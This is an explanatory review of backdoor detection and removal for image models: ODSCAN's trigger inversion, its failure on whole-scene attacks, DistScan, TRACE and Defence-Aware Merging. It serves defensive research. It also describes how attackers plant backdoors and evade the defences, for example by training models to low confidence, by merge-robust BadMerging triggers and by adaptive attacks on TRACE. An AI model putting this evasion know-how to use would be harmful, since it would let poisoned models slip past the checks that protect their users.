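ODSCAN starts by choosing a few likely pairs of victim and target classes. For each victim class, it puts random patches on or near objects of that class in clean images. It then averages the scores that nearby candidates give to every other class, and keeps the five pairs with the highest averages. In a model with a backdoor that made it label horses as bears, "bear" scored second only to "horse" on pictures of horses. Cheng and colleagues explain that poisoning brings the two classes closer together inside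 the model, so even a patch that vaguely resembles the trigger moves the scores towards the target class.

They checked this step on 36 backdoored models, 12 for each of three effects. The right pair was among the top five in 35 models, but among the top two in only 28. Keeping ten pairs did not help with the remaining model.

For each of the five pairs, ODSCAN then optimises a patch. It begins with a warm-up loss that covers all the candidates the trigger might affect:

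L_warm = Σ_i B(b_i, b̂) · ℓ(l_i, y_t)

The sum runs over every candidate i, with box b_i and class probabilities l_i. The victim object's box is b̂, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss for the target class y_t. Minimising the sum pushes candidates with B = 1 towards the target class and the rest, which have B = −1, away from it. B is 1 when a candidate's IoU with b̂ is at least 0.5 if the victim is an ordinary object, or below 0.5 if the victim class is "background".

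The warm-up usually does not produce a working trigger, because most of the candidates will never change and they dominate the sum. After about 20 rounds, ODSCAN multiplies each term by p_i, the candidate's current confidence in the target class:

L_select = Σ_i B(b_i, b̂) · p_i · ℓ(l_i, y_t)

With plain cross-entropy, the gradient on a candidate's target logit has magnitude 1 − p. This is 0.7 for a promising candidate at p = 0.3 and almost 1 for a hopeless one at p = 0.000001, so thousands of hopeless candidates outweigh a few promising ones. If the new factor acts as a fixed weight at each step, the magnitudes become 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and about 0.000001, and the promising candidates dominate. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the loss fell slowly throughout the warm-up and then dropped sharply once the weighting began.

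### Confining the patch to a polygon

Neural Cleanse's mask can take any shape, which makes it hard to recover a trigger that works only in its exact form. Cheng and colleagues showed this on a round 13 model whose trigger was a grey triangle. They gave Neural Cleanse's search the right position, size and target class, but the pattern it returned looked nothing like a triangle and had a very low ASR. ODSCAN recovered a close copy of the triangle with an ASR of 100%.

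ODSCAN restricts the patch to a small square, usually 5% to 10% as wide as the image, and cuts a polygon out of it with four straight lines. Eight numbers set the positions of the lines, and the optimiser adjusts them together with the patch's colours. A pixel belongs to the polygon if it is on the inner side of all four lines. A strict yes-or-no test would again give the optimiser no direction, so ODSCAN uses a smooth version:

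H(v) = tanh(γ·v)/2 + 0.5

The value v is positive on the inner side of a line and negative on the outer side, and γ sets how sharp the edge is. With γ = 10, a pixel at v = 0.2 gets 0.98, one at 0.1 gets 0.88 and one at −0.1 gets 0.12. ODSCAN multiplies the results for the four lines, so a pixel well outside any one of them is close to 0. The lines can form triangles, rectangles and trapezoids, and combining the polygon with an ordinary mask allows more complicated shapes.

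ODSCAN's detection rate depends heavily on the size of the square. On 12 backdoored and 12 clean models, it detected 11 backdoors with a square 6% as wide as the image, five at 12% and three at 25%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the size of the real triggers, which were usually 5% to 10% as wide as the image. A larger square gives the optimiser more room to find patterns that don't match the trigger closely enough.

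### Natural patches and the final test

A clean object detector also has weaknesses that a patch can exploit. In one TrojAI model, a patch covering part of a traffic sign made the model mistake the sign for a similar-looking one 60% of the time, although nobody had planted such a trigger. The patch also resembled triggers that the organisers had used elsewhere. Such natural adversarial patches cause false alarms because the search finds patches that cause misclassification, whether or not an attacker planted them.

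Neural Cleanse makes this decision by size, but ODSCAN fixes the approximate size of the patch in advance. The ASR alone is not enough either. Natural patches often exceed 50%, and ODSCAN may recover a real trigger only well enough to reach 50% to 70%. ODSCAN therefore also uses the confidence of the boxes that the patch produces, and reports a backdoor only if

ASR ≥ 0.6 and confidence in the target class ≥ 0.8

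Cheng and colleagues chose these thresholds using TrojAI's public training models. The recovered patches had an average ASR of about 0.42 in clean models and 0.85 in backdoored ones. Confidence averaged over 0.95 for five triggers from backdoored models and 0.8 for five natural patches from clean models. Since 0.8 is also the confidence threshold, some natural patches with a high enough ASR will presumably pass the test.

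### Results in the contests

ODSCAN came first in round 13, with a ROC-AUC of 0.926 on the hidden test models. The next best team reached 0.763, and the best result from analysing the models' weights was 0.694. ODSCAN took about 431 seconds per model, within the ten-minute limit. Its cross-entropy was 0.283, making it the only entry to meet the organisers' goal of less than 0.34.

In round 10, ODSCAN came second with a ROC-AUC of 0.951, against 0.963 for the winner. Cheng and colleagues guessed that the winner had combined trigger inversion with a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored models. They argued that this approach suited round 10's uniform models but scored only 0.763 in round 13. However, Reese and colleagues later identified the winning entry as a customised version of ODSCAN from the group that developed it, which undermines that argument.

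The ODSCAN paper gives two totals for the models it tested. The larger is 694, with 334 clean and 360 backdoored. TrojAI supplied 594 of these (304 clean and 290 backdoored), which matches the combined size of both rounds' training and test sets in Reese and colleagues' list. The other 100 match the number of models that Cheng and colleagues trained to test further attacks.

The ODSCAN paper adapts four trigger-inversion methods from image classification and compares ODSCAN with them. It reports an average accuracy of 0.94 for ODSCAN and 0.61 for these baselines. The percentages below are for the 265 models in the two public training sets. Pixel is a later refinement of Neural Cleanse's search. ABS does not suit transformers, so it was not run on DETR.

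| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | Accuracy | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN | 95.3% | 5.9% | 94.7% | 0.12 h |
| TABOR | 31.8% | 9.6% | 61.9% | 52.8 h |
| ABS | 34.2% | 14.2% | 60.7% | 0.14 h |
| Neural Cleanse | 34.9% | 19.9% | 58.1% | 50.6 h |
| Pixel | 17.8% | 7.4% | 56.2% | 49.7 h |

ODSCAN's thresholds came from the same training models, so its accuracy here is probably somewhat inflated. The baselines had a similar advantage because Cheng and colleagues also gave each one its best threshold. The contest scores are better evidence of how ODSCAN performs on unfamiliar models, although TrojAI's organisers built the hidden models in the same way as the public ones.

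In the training sets, ODSCAN detected all 15 relocation backdoors, 50 of 52 misclassification backdoors and 44 of 47 disappearance backdoors. Injection backdoors were the hardest to detect, and it found 14 of 16. A model with an injection backdoor learns to recognise the trigger itself as an object, so a random patch has to resemble the trigger fairly closely before the target class stands out. ODSCAN's accuracy was lowest, at 84%, for SSD models trained on synthetic street scenes, where it wrongly flagged 3 of the 16 clean models.

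### What each part contributes

Cheng and colleagues removed one part of ODSCAN at a time and tested each reduced version on 12 backdoored and 12 clean models from the synthetic street scenes.

| Version | Backdoors detected | Clean models flagged | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 449 s |
| No ranking of class pairs | 11 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 8,565 s |
| Square patch instead of polygon | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 463 s |
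| No narrowing to promising boxes | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 510 s |
| No confidence test | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 444 s |

The polygon made the largest difference to detection, which fits the organisers' efforts to make triggers work only in their exact form. Ranking the class pairs mainly saved time. The confidence test prevented three false alarms but caused the method to miss one backdoor. ODSCAN detected 11 backdoors with 10 or 20 warm-up rounds, 10 with no warm-up and 9 with 30 rounds. With only 12 backdoored models, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

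### Django, the earlier method

Django, the same group's first attempt at the problem, also weights the candidates unequally. A candidate's weight depends on its overlap with the victim object and on a bell curve over its confidence in the target class. The curve starts centred at a confidence of 0.1, and the optimiser moves and narrows it during the search. Candidates that are close to changing get the most weight, and those that have already changed get less. ODSCAN's simpler weight, p, has a similar effect, because the resulting pull of p(1 − p) is strongest at 0.5 and fades towards 0 and 1.

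The two methods differ more in how they choose class pairs. Django uses clean images without patches and keeps a pair if the target class appears often enough among the top five predictions for the victim's candidates. On COCO, this cut the average number of pairs from 6,320 to 93, whereas ODSCAN keeps five. Partly for this reason, Django was slower, taking 2,129 seconds for Faster R-CNN models trained on synthetic street scenes, while ODSCAN took about 800.

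Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 TrojAI models with misclassification or disappearance backdoors. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.913, compared with about 0.59 for the baselines. ODSCAN averaged 0.935 on the public training models, but the two studies used different selections of models, so this small gap is not evidence that ODSCAN detects those two effects better. ODSCAN's clearer advantage is that it also handled injection and relocation in TrojAI. Django had a ROC-AUC of 0.8 in a small test on appearance backdoors and has no published result for relocation.

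### Tests on other attacks

Cheng and colleagues also trained their own backdoored models. In one attack, a single trigger changed the label of every object in the image to the target class. ODSCAN detected all ten backdoored models for each of SSD and Faster R-CNN, and nine of ten for YOLOv3, another common design. It raised no false alarms.

Another attack uses a combination of two ordinary objects as the trigger instead of an artificial patch. For instance, the detector labels a traffic light as a "bus" when it is next to a certain sign. The attacker changes only the labels of the training images. ODSCAN found 39 of 40 such backdoors. One of the two objects acts as the trigger for an attack on the other, and ODSCAN can recover a patch that looks like the triggering object. Neural Cleanse would be expected to miss this kind of semantic trigger in a classifier. ODSCAN probably benefits from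 traffic signs being small and looking much the same in every synthetic street scene.

ODSCAN was 95% accurate on ten clean and ten backdoored models trained on KITTI, a collection of real driving scenes. The trigger made the backdoored models label pedestrians as cars. The patches ODSCAN recovers can also help repair a model through unlearning, as Neural Cleanse's can. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, unlearning brought the ASR close to zero for misclassification, injection and relocation backdoors, while further training without the patches worked only against relocation.

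### Attackers who know about ODSCAN

Cheng and colleagues tested whether ODSCAN's polygon could recover more complicated shapes, using a hollow circle, an irregular polygon and a miniature traffic sign as triggers. The recovered patches closely resembled all three and had an ASR of 100%. In these tests, they gave ODSCAN the target class, so it didn't have to rank the pairs. They also trained 30 models with backdoors that had several effects at once, such as making one object appear and another disappear. ODSCAN detected all 30, since finding any one effect is enough.

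The confidence test is easier to evade. An attacker who controls training can train the model to be only moderately confident about triggered objects. Cheng and colleagues tested this with intended confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.51. ODSCAN still recovered patches with an ASR of 100%, but their confidences were 0.73, 0.57 and 0.50. The researchers consider the method robust because the comparable figure for a clean model was 0.002. Yet all three values are below the threshold of 0.8, so the paper's decision rule would classify these models as clean. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch the first two, and perhaps the third, but it would also admit many of the natural patches the test is meant to exclude.

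Shen and colleagues tried the same attack on Django, which detected the models at 0.8 and 0.6 but missed the one at 0.51. That model's backdoor worked every time if the user accepted boxes with a confidence above 0.1, but only 57% of the time with a cut-off of 0.6 and 4% with 0.8. The attack therefore mainly threatens systems that act on uncertain detections.

### Where the assumptions fail

ODSCAN assumes that the trigger is a small patch, either in the background or on an object without covering it completely. The defender needs the model's weights and a few clean images, usually 20 per class. Megum1's public code, *ODSCAN*, has lighter default settings than the paper's, with five images and the top three class pairs. It uses separate programs for triggers that cause objects to be misclassified and triggers that make objects appear.

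ODSCAN came close to detecting two of the backdoors it missed in round 13. In one relocation attack, the trigger had to cover the whole traffic sign. A patch that covered only part of the sign had an ASR of 50%, just short of the threshold. Cheng and colleagues argue that a trigger that hides the object it targets is not a legitimate attack, but a user of the model might not care about the distinction. In an injection attack, none of the 30 random patches that ODSCAN tried per class looked enough like the trigger to reveal the target class. With 500 patches, one did, but the scan took much longer.

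The polygon restriction can also make ODSCAN miss a backdoor. Cheng and colleagues trained an SSD model with a trigger made of random marks scattered over the entire image, which had an ASR of 99.4%. ODSCAN identified the right pair of classes, but the best patch it found had an ASR of 10% and a confidence of 0.13, so it missed the backdoor. When they removed the restriction, the search found a trigger with an ASR of 100% and a confidence of 0.94. They kept the restriction because object detectors are mostly used in the physical world, where an attacker can stick a patch on a sign much more easily than change a whole scene.

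## Backdoors that affect a whole scene, which ODSCAN missed

ODSCAN searches for a small patch that changes a nearby object from one class to another. Some backdoors instead affect every object in the picture. A single trigger can make a detector miss all the cars and pedestrians on a road, give them all the same label, or report dozens of objects that are not there.

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) tested ODSCAN on 216 models with backdoors of this kind, and ODSCAN detected none of them. The paper's own method, DistScan, does not look for a trigger, and its accuracy in the same tests averaged 97%.

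### From one object to every object

The standard names for these attacks come from Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, who defined four:

- Object generation (OGA): the model reports a false object of the target class around the trigger, which can be anywhere in the image.
- Regional misclassification (RMA): a trigger at the corner of an object changes that object's label to the target class.
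- Object disappearance (ODA): a trigger at the corner of an object makes the model miss it.
- Global misclassification (GMA): one trigger in the corner of the image changes the label of every object to the target class.

Only GMA affects the whole scene. Chan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly labels everything on a highway as a person and brakes. They found that further training on a different, clean dataset did not remove their backdoors.

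*Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added two more whole-scene attacks. BLINDING makes the detector treat every object as background. SPONGE floods the output with false objects, which also slows the detector because it has to remove duplicates among so many boxes. The trigger works anywhere in the scene and can be an ordinary object such as a basketball. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that most earlier triggers cause errors only nearby, which makes those triggers easier for a defence to find. Their attacker has to control the training, whereas the attacker in *BadDet* only alters a dataset.

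### No detections in 216 backdoored models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained 288 models using two architectures, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and two photo datasets, COCO and the 20-class PASCAL VOC. For each of the four combinations, they trained 18 clean models and 18 with each of the SPONGE, BLINDING and GMA backdoors. They randomly varied the trigger's pattern, size and position, as well as the poisoning rate.

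They kept only backdoors that worked very well. The usual accuracy score for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. Every backdoored model had to score above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones.

The table shows the share of models that each method classified correctly. MIA (module inconsistency analysis) is an earlier method that cannot run on YOLOv5.

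| Backdoor and dataset | DistScan, YOLOv5 | DistScan, Faster R-CNN | MIA, Faster R-CNN | ODSCAN, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE, VOC | 100% | 97.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| SPONGE, COCO | 100% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| BLINDING, VOC | 100% | 100% | 88.9% | 50.0% |
| BLINDING, COCO | 97.2% | 94.4% | 77.8% | 50.0% |
| GMA, VOC | 100% | 91.7% | 86.1% | 50.0% |
| GMA, COCO | 91.7% | 100% | 58.3% | 50.0% |

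ODSCAN classified every model as clean, and half of the models in each comparison were clean, so its accuracy was 50% throughout. Wang, Zhao and colleagues increased its search from 30 iterations to 100, but ODSCAN still recovered no meaningful trigger.

The accuracy figures somewhat overstate the performance of all three methods, because the researchers set each threshold to the value that worked best on the test models. They evidently did this separately for each attack, because the same 18 clean YOLOv5 models trained on COCO gave DistScan one false alarm in the BLINDING comparison and none in the other two. A defender doesn't know which attack to tune for. However, DistScan's ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was between 0.91 and 1.00 in all twelve settings.

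### Where ODSCAN's search breaks down

ODSCAN first puts random patches on or near objects and keeps the five pairs of victim and target classes that look most promising. Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that whole-scene backdoors involve no specific pair, so this step has nothing to find.

This explanation fits SPONGE well. Its false objects can belong to any class, so no single target class stands out. If ODSCAN searches for a patch that turns background into a bus, the backdoor helps that search little, because it produces chairs and dogs just as readily.

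The explanation is weaker for the other two attacks. A GMA backdoor with the target class "bus" turns objects of every other class into buses. On COCO, that makes 79 correct pairs of original and target class, and ODSCAN needs to find only one. BLINDING turns every class into background. ODSCAN treats ordinary disappearance backdoors as the same kind of change, and it detected nearly all of them in TrojAI's training models.

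ODSCAN also assumes that a trigger works close to its object. This assumption should not matter much here either, because a trigger that works anywhere in the image also works next to an object, where ODSCAN tries its patches. It would matter if a model responded to the trigger only in one corner of the image.

ODSCAN is more likely to fail on GMA and BLINDING at the next step, when it tries to recover the patch. Wang, Zhao and colleagues report that ODSCAN searched for a patch of one solid colour. Such a patch cannot reproduce a chessboard or any other structured pattern, however long the search runs. The triggers also varied in size, while ODSCAN fixes the size of its patch in advance. In its developers' tests, it missed most backdoors when the patch was too large. A poor patch then fails the final test of ASR and confidence, so ODSCAN reports the model as clean.

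### Do the two ODSCAN results conflict?

Cheng and colleagues, who developed ODSCAN, reported that it works against the *BadDet* attacks, but they tested it only on GMA. They counted the other three attacks as covered by their TrojAI results, because TrojAI's backdoors have the same effects.

For SPONGE and BLINDING, then, there is no conflict. Cheng and colleagues did not test either one, and they say that their general definition of a backdoor summarises existing attacks and may not cover future ones. For GMA, the two teams got opposite results:

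| | Cheng and colleagues | Wang, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | synthetic street scenes | VOC and COCO photographs |
| Architectures | SSD, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN |
| Triggers | as in *BadDet* | varied pattern, size and position |
| ODSCAN's patch | polygon with any pattern of colours | solid colour |
| GMA backdoors detected | 29 of 30 | 0 of 72 |

The strength of the backdoors does not explain the difference, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues kept only very effective ones. The number of iterations probably doesn't either, because 30 is the normal number in the original ODSCAN paper, with 20 for the warm-up and 10 for the narrower search.

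The solid-colour patch is harder to reconcile with the original ODSCAN paper, where the search adjusts a whole pattern of colours inside the polygon and recovered a close copy of a miniature traffic sign. Wang, Zhao and colleagues write that they used that paper's settings, but their description does not match its method. They may have used a simpler version of the program.

Another experiment suggests that the whole-scene effect is not the only cause of ODSCAN's poor results. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained another 360 models on VOC, adding OGA, RMA and ODA and two more architectures, YOLOv8 and DETR. ODSCAN's average ROC-AUC over the 18 new settings was 0.58. Judging by the number of settings, about 12 of them used the three local attacks, which have the clear target class and nearby trigger that ODSCAN expects. Even if ODSCAN did no better than chance on the rest, its average on the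 local attacks would be only about 0.62. By comparison, it scored 0.926 and 0.951 in TrojAI's contests.

The two GMA results conflict if each is taken as a general claim about ODSCAN. Either ODSCAN depends heavily on triggers and images like TrojAI's, or the version in the later study was not working properly. Running that version on a few TrojAI models would help show which. Until then, a "no trigger found" result from ODSCAN is weak evidence that a model is clean, unless the user has good reason to expect a small, simple patch.

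### DistScan: a shift in the class counts

DistScan detects backdoors by counting the classes of an object detector's raw candidate boxes, before the detector filters them. In a clean model, these classes occur in about the same proportions as in the training data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that backdoor training disturbs these proportions, even on images without the trigger.

The defender runs the model on clean images and drops every candidate with a confidence below 0.0005. She counts the rest by class and converts the counts to shares, B. She then compares B with the shares in the training data, R, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

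JS(B, R) = ½ · KL(B, M) + ½ · KL(R, M), where M = (B + R)/2

KL(P, M) is the sum of P_c · ln(P_c / M_c) over all classes c. The result is zero when B and R are identical and grows as they become more different. If it exceeds a threshold, DistScan reports a backdoor.

Suppose a training set contains 50% cars, 30% people and 20% bicycles. A clean model whose candidates are 48% cars, 31% people and 21% bicycles has a divergence of about 0.0002. If a backdoor with the target class "person" shifts the shares to 35%, 50% and 15%, the divergence is about 0.021, roughly a hundred times as large.

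The direction of the shift in class shares fits the attacks. GMA, OGA and RMA made the target class more common among the candidates, and ODA made the class it hides less common. SPONGE and BLINDING changed the shares of many classes at once. Cheng and colleagues had predicted that simple tests could expose triggers that work from far away, and DistScan is arguably such a test.

DistScan's average ROC-AUC was lower, at 0.87, in the further experiment with local attacks and new architectures, but it still had the best score in every setting.

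### What DistScan needs and what could defeat it

The defender needs the model's candidate predictions, clean images and the number of objects of each class in the training data, but not the model's weights. Wang, Zhao and colleagues note that TrojAI supplied such statistics and that many public models come with a description of their training data. But an attacker who supplies the model can publish false counts that match the backdoored model.

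Faster R-CNN's second stage classifies regions cut out of the image, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave it cropped pictures of single objects, ten for each class. Accuracy fell from about 96% to 68% on both datasets when they used randomly chosen full images instead. YOLOv5 worked well with full images.

Faster R-CNN was also sensitive to the confidence cut-off. With no cut-off, accuracy was 50%, because the model starts with the same number of candidates for every class. Raising the cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 made no difference on VOC but reduced accuracy on COCO from 95% to 68%. The researchers compared these settings on the same models they used for the main results, so a new architecture might need different settings.

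Some backdoors may leave the class counts almost unchanged. A backdoor that only moves an object's box does not change the object's label, and one that swaps two equally common classes could leave both counts about the same. An adaptive attacker who controls training could also penalise any departure from the normal class shares, much as adaptive attackers against MM-BD penalised a large margin.

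False alarms are possible too. The clean models in the study differed in learning rate, batch size and random seed, but a developer could also shift the class shares without any attack by giving rare classes extra weight in training or by adapting a model to new data.

### Module inconsistency analysis

The other competing method in the DistScan study looks for disagreement between two parts of the model. Faster R-CNN uses one module to propose regions that may contain an object and a second module to classify them. Zhang (2024) argues in *Towards Robust Object Detection* that a backdoor usually sits mainly in one module. With the trigger present, the first module might still mark a pedestrian as an object while the second classifies the same region as background.

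For each proposed region i, the method compares the two modules' classification scores, r_i and p_i:

s_i = ‖r_i − p_i‖₁

It discards negligible differences, averages the rest and reports a backdoor if the average is above a threshold. Zhang tested four two-stage detectors with a disappearance backdoor triggered by a white patch. The averages were 0.46 to 0.55 for clean models and 0.61 to 0.72 for backdoored ones, so a threshold of 0.58 separated the two groups.

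However, the published procedure computes these scores on images that contain the trigger. A defender checking an unfamiliar model has no such images, and neither does the defender in the DistScan study, so the method may have run there without the input it depends on.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues explain its failure differently, saying that whole-scene attacks alter both stages and so remove the disagreement. The results only partly support this. BLINDING alters both stages, yet the method caught 24 of 36 backdoored models with no false alarms. On GMA it caught 31 of 36, but it also flagged 12 of the 18 clean models on COCO.

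With SPONGE the ROC-AUC was 0.00, meaning that the backdoored models had lower inconsistency scores than the clean ones in practically every pairing. The backdoor clearly made the two modules agree more, whereas the method tests for them agreeing less. A detector that flagged unusually high agreement would have caught nearly all of these models, though it would have missed the disappearance backdoors in the original study.

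Zhang also proposes repairing the model by resetting the more inconsistent module to random weights and retraining the model on clean images. In Faster R-CNN, this raised the mAP on triggered images from 0.088 to 0.285, while retraining alone raised it to 0.149. The mAP on clean images fell from 0.337 to 0.285, a larger loss than the "less than 4%" in the paper's summary.

### TRACE: testing each image as it arrives

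*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a test-time defence for users who see only a model's final boxes, labels and confidences. TRACE needs no weights or training data, only some publicly available pictures of backgrounds and objects. Several of the same researchers had developed the *Detector Collapse* attacks.

TRACE first checks for false objects by changing the background. It faintly blends about 30 scenes into the image, one at a time, and records how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. A detector relies partly on context, so its confidence in a real banana may fall when a fire is blended into the leaves around it. Its confidence in a trigger that it detects as a person barely changes, because it has learned to respond to the trigger alone.

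Some real objects are just as stable. Stop signs, for example, all look alike, so a model can recognise them almost anywhere. TRACE compares each suspiciously stable object with a reference picture of its class and ignores those that look similar enough. A patch labelled "person" looks nothing like a person, so TRACE still treats it as suspicious.

A disappearance trigger produces no box whose confidence TRACE could measure, so TRACE pastes a stop sign into the image at many positions and measures the model's confidence in the sign. In a clean image, this confidence is high almost everywhere. It drops sharply when the sign is close to a trigger. When the sign covers the trigger completely, the confidence recovers and the hidden objects may reappear.

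The final score combines the two tests:

score = σ(variance across sign positions) − σ(variance across backgrounds)

The function σ maps each variance to a value between 0 and 1. A high score means that results changed more than usual as the sign moved, or less than usual as the background changed. TRACE rejects the image if the score is above a threshold.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested TRACE against seven attacks on three datasets and three architectures. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.90, compared with roughly 0.65 for Detector Cleanse, the test-time defence from *BadDet*. On YOLO models trained on COCO, TRACE scored 0.92 against GMA and 0.97 against the disappearance version of *Detector Collapse*. It scored lower on DETR, with 0.77 against GMA on VOC. They did not test TRACE against SPONGE, which makes a detector report many false objects.

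These scores measure how well TRACE separates triggered images from clean ones, so they are not comparable with DistScan's, which measure how well it separates backdoored models from clean ones. Because TRACE does not recover the trigger, it does not have to guess the trigger's colours, shape or size, or which classes it affects. This is a considerable advantage, since ODSCAN's search can fail at these guesses. But TRACE cannot show that a model is clean before use, and it provides no recovered trigger for unlearning.

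It is also slow, because at the recommended settings each image requires 30 extra runs of the detector with new backgrounds and 50 with pasted signs. A car camera that takes 30 pictures a second would require 2,400 extra runs every second.

An attacker who knows about TRACE can weaken it by training the model to react to both tests in the same way with and without the trigger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that this also weakens the backdoor, and they conclude that TRACE resists such attacks. But one of their disappearance backdoors still had an ASR of 75%, which is dangerous if the trigger hides pedestrians. TRACE's ROC-AUC against that backdoor fell to 0.58, only slightly better than chance.

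## Removing backdoors when models for several tasks are merged

DistScan and TRACE can flag a backdoored model but don't repair it. Defence-Aware Merging (DAM) tries to weaken any backdoors while combining several people's models into one, without first checking whether there are any. Yang, Tang and colleagues introduced the method in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

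Merging is popular because it takes little compute and doesn't require the original training data. Someone who wants one model for traffic signs, car makes and satellite photographs can download a model for each task and combine their weights. But they have to trust every contributor, because one poisoned model may be enough to compromise the merged model.

### Adding up task vectors

The contributors must all start from the same original model, often a version of CLIP, the image-and-text model. Each contributor fine-tunes it, which means training it further on one task. The task vector is the change that this makes to the weights:

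τ_i = θ_i − θ_pre

Here θ_pre stands for the original weights and θ_i for the weights after fine-tuning on task i. The merged model adds a share of every task vector to the original weights:

θ_merged = θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λ_nτ_n

The merging coefficients λ lie between 0 and 1. Plain averaging sets them all to 1/n, and a common method called task arithmetic sets them all to 0.3.

Take a model with only three weights, originally (1.0, 2.0, 0.0). A traffic-sign model with the weights (1.4, 2.0, 0.0) has the task vector (0.4, 0, 0). A satellite-photo model with the weights (1.2, 1.5, 1.0) has the task vector (0.2, −0.5, 1.0). Task arithmetic gives

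(1.0, 2.0, 0.0) + 0.3 × (0.6, −0.5, 1.0) = (1.18, 1.85, 0.30)

If the third weight carries a backdoor in the satellite model, the merged model keeps only 30% of the change to that weight. This may be too little for the trigger to work, so merging alone can disable some backdoors.

### One poisoned contributor

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, merged six image classifiers, one of which had a backdoor. An ordinary BadNets patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% in the backdoored model before merging, but 5% or less afterwards. Their own attack, which they designed to work at any merging coefficient, still had an ASR of 97% to nearly 100% with five merging methods. With task arithmetic, clean accuracy was 76.4%, against 76.5% without the attack, so someone merging the models would not have detected the attack by checking clean accuracy.

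The attacker could also target another contributor's task. In one test, the attacker fine-tuned the poisoned model on CIFAR-100, a dataset of everyday objects, while another contributor supplied a clean traffic-sign model. The trigger made the merged model classify other traffic signs as stop signs 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the merging method.

Yang, Tang and colleagues call the first effect backdoor succession and the second backdoor transfer. They show succession with a backdoored model for EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs. The backdoor's ASR was 100% before merging and at least 91% afterwards with each of the ten merging methods they tried.

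The evidence for transfer is weaker. A clean EuroSAT model classified 24% of triggered images as the target class. After merging with Concrete AdaMerging, this rose to between 52% and 60% in three tests, each with different poisoned contributors. The similar increases suggest that merging itself made the model more susceptible to the trigger, regardless of which contributors were poisoned. Merging six clean models would test this, but the paper's tables do not include such a merge.

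### How DAM decides which weights to reset

The defender has the contributors' models, some unlabelled images for each task and the original model, which DAM assumes is clean. DAM learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each weight and multiplies that weight's entry in every task vector by it. A value of 1 keeps the contributors' changes to the weight, and a value of 0 undoes them. In the example above, the mask (1, 1, 0) would remove the backdoor by resetting the third weight to 0.0, but it would also remove anything useful that the satellite model stored there.

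The design has two masks. The task-shared mask, M₁, deals with weights that several tasks use and where their changes interfere with each other. The backdoor-detection mask, M₂, deals with weights that seem to be linked to a backdoor. DAM looks for the masks that minimise this sum over all tasks:

L(clean images, M₁) + α · L(images with a synthetic pattern, M₁ ⊙ M₂)

L is the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how uncertain they are and requires no labels. With two classes, probabilities of 98% and 2% have an entropy of about 0.10, while 50% and 50% have an entropy of 0.69. A larger α puts more emphasis on safety than on accuracy.

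The program repeats four steps:

1. It applies the mask to the task vectors, scales up what remains so that the changes do not become too small, and merges the models.
2. It adjusts the merging coefficients to make the predictions on clean images more confident.
3. It adjusts one synthetic pattern per task, which stands in for the unknown trigger.
4. It adjusts the mask to reduce both terms of the sum.

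Yang, Tang and colleagues set M₁ equal to M₂ in practice to make the problem easier to solve. Their experiments therefore used a single mask trained with two losses, and that mask does not show which weights DAM associates with a backdoor.

### What replaces the unknown trigger

For each task, DAM optimises a single pattern that it adds to every image. It limits only the total change the pattern makes to pixel values, so a limit of 50 would let it change 50 values by 1 or 5,000 values by 0.01. DAM does not need to guess the trigger's position, shape or target class, and unlike Neural Cleanse, it does not test whether the pattern is unusually small.

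The defence still relies on a trigger signature in the model's internal features. Yang, Tang and colleagues assume that a trigger shifts these features in much the same way for every image, wherever it appears and however the attacker planted it. They also assume that a pattern optimised on a backdoored model causes a similar shift, and that the weights most sensitive to the pattern are the ones linked to the backdoor. An input-specific trigger might not fit these assumptions. The two attacks used to build the backdoored models, TrojViT and BadViT, both use patches, so the experiments do not show whether the defence would work against such a trigger.

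Another problem with the published equations is that step 3 adjusts the pattern and step 4 adjusts the mask, both to make predictions more confident. In most adversarial methods, these two steps would work against each other. A successful trigger produces confident wrong answers, which have low entropy, so the loss does not penalise them. The equations therefore do not explain why the mask should remove a backdoor, and the support for DAM comes from its results.

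### Results on six tasks

The main experiment merged six CLIP classifiers, two with TrojViT backdoors and four clean. The table gives the ASR for each task. Concrete AdaMerging, the most accurate competing method, also uses a mask to reduce interference between tasks but has no protection against backdoors. The "separate clean models" are unmerged versions of the six classifiers, all without backdoors.

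| Task | Contributor | Random guessing | Separate clean models | Concrete AdaMerging | DAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | clean | 10% | 20.8% | 16.4% | 14.6% |
| Stanford Cars | clean | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | backdoored | 2.2% | 42.1% | 46.0% | 43.4% |
| EuroSAT (satellite photos) | backdoored | 10% | 24.4% | 95.7% | 85.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | clean | 10% | 36.2% | 44.7% | 47.1% |
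| DTD (textures) | clean | 2.1% | 22.8% | 22.2% | 23.0% |
| Average | | 5.8% | 24.8% | 37.7% | 35.8% |

Yang, Tang and colleagues say DAM lowers ASR by 2 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 1 point. In this experiment, ASR fell by 1.9 points, at the low end, and clean accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.2%.

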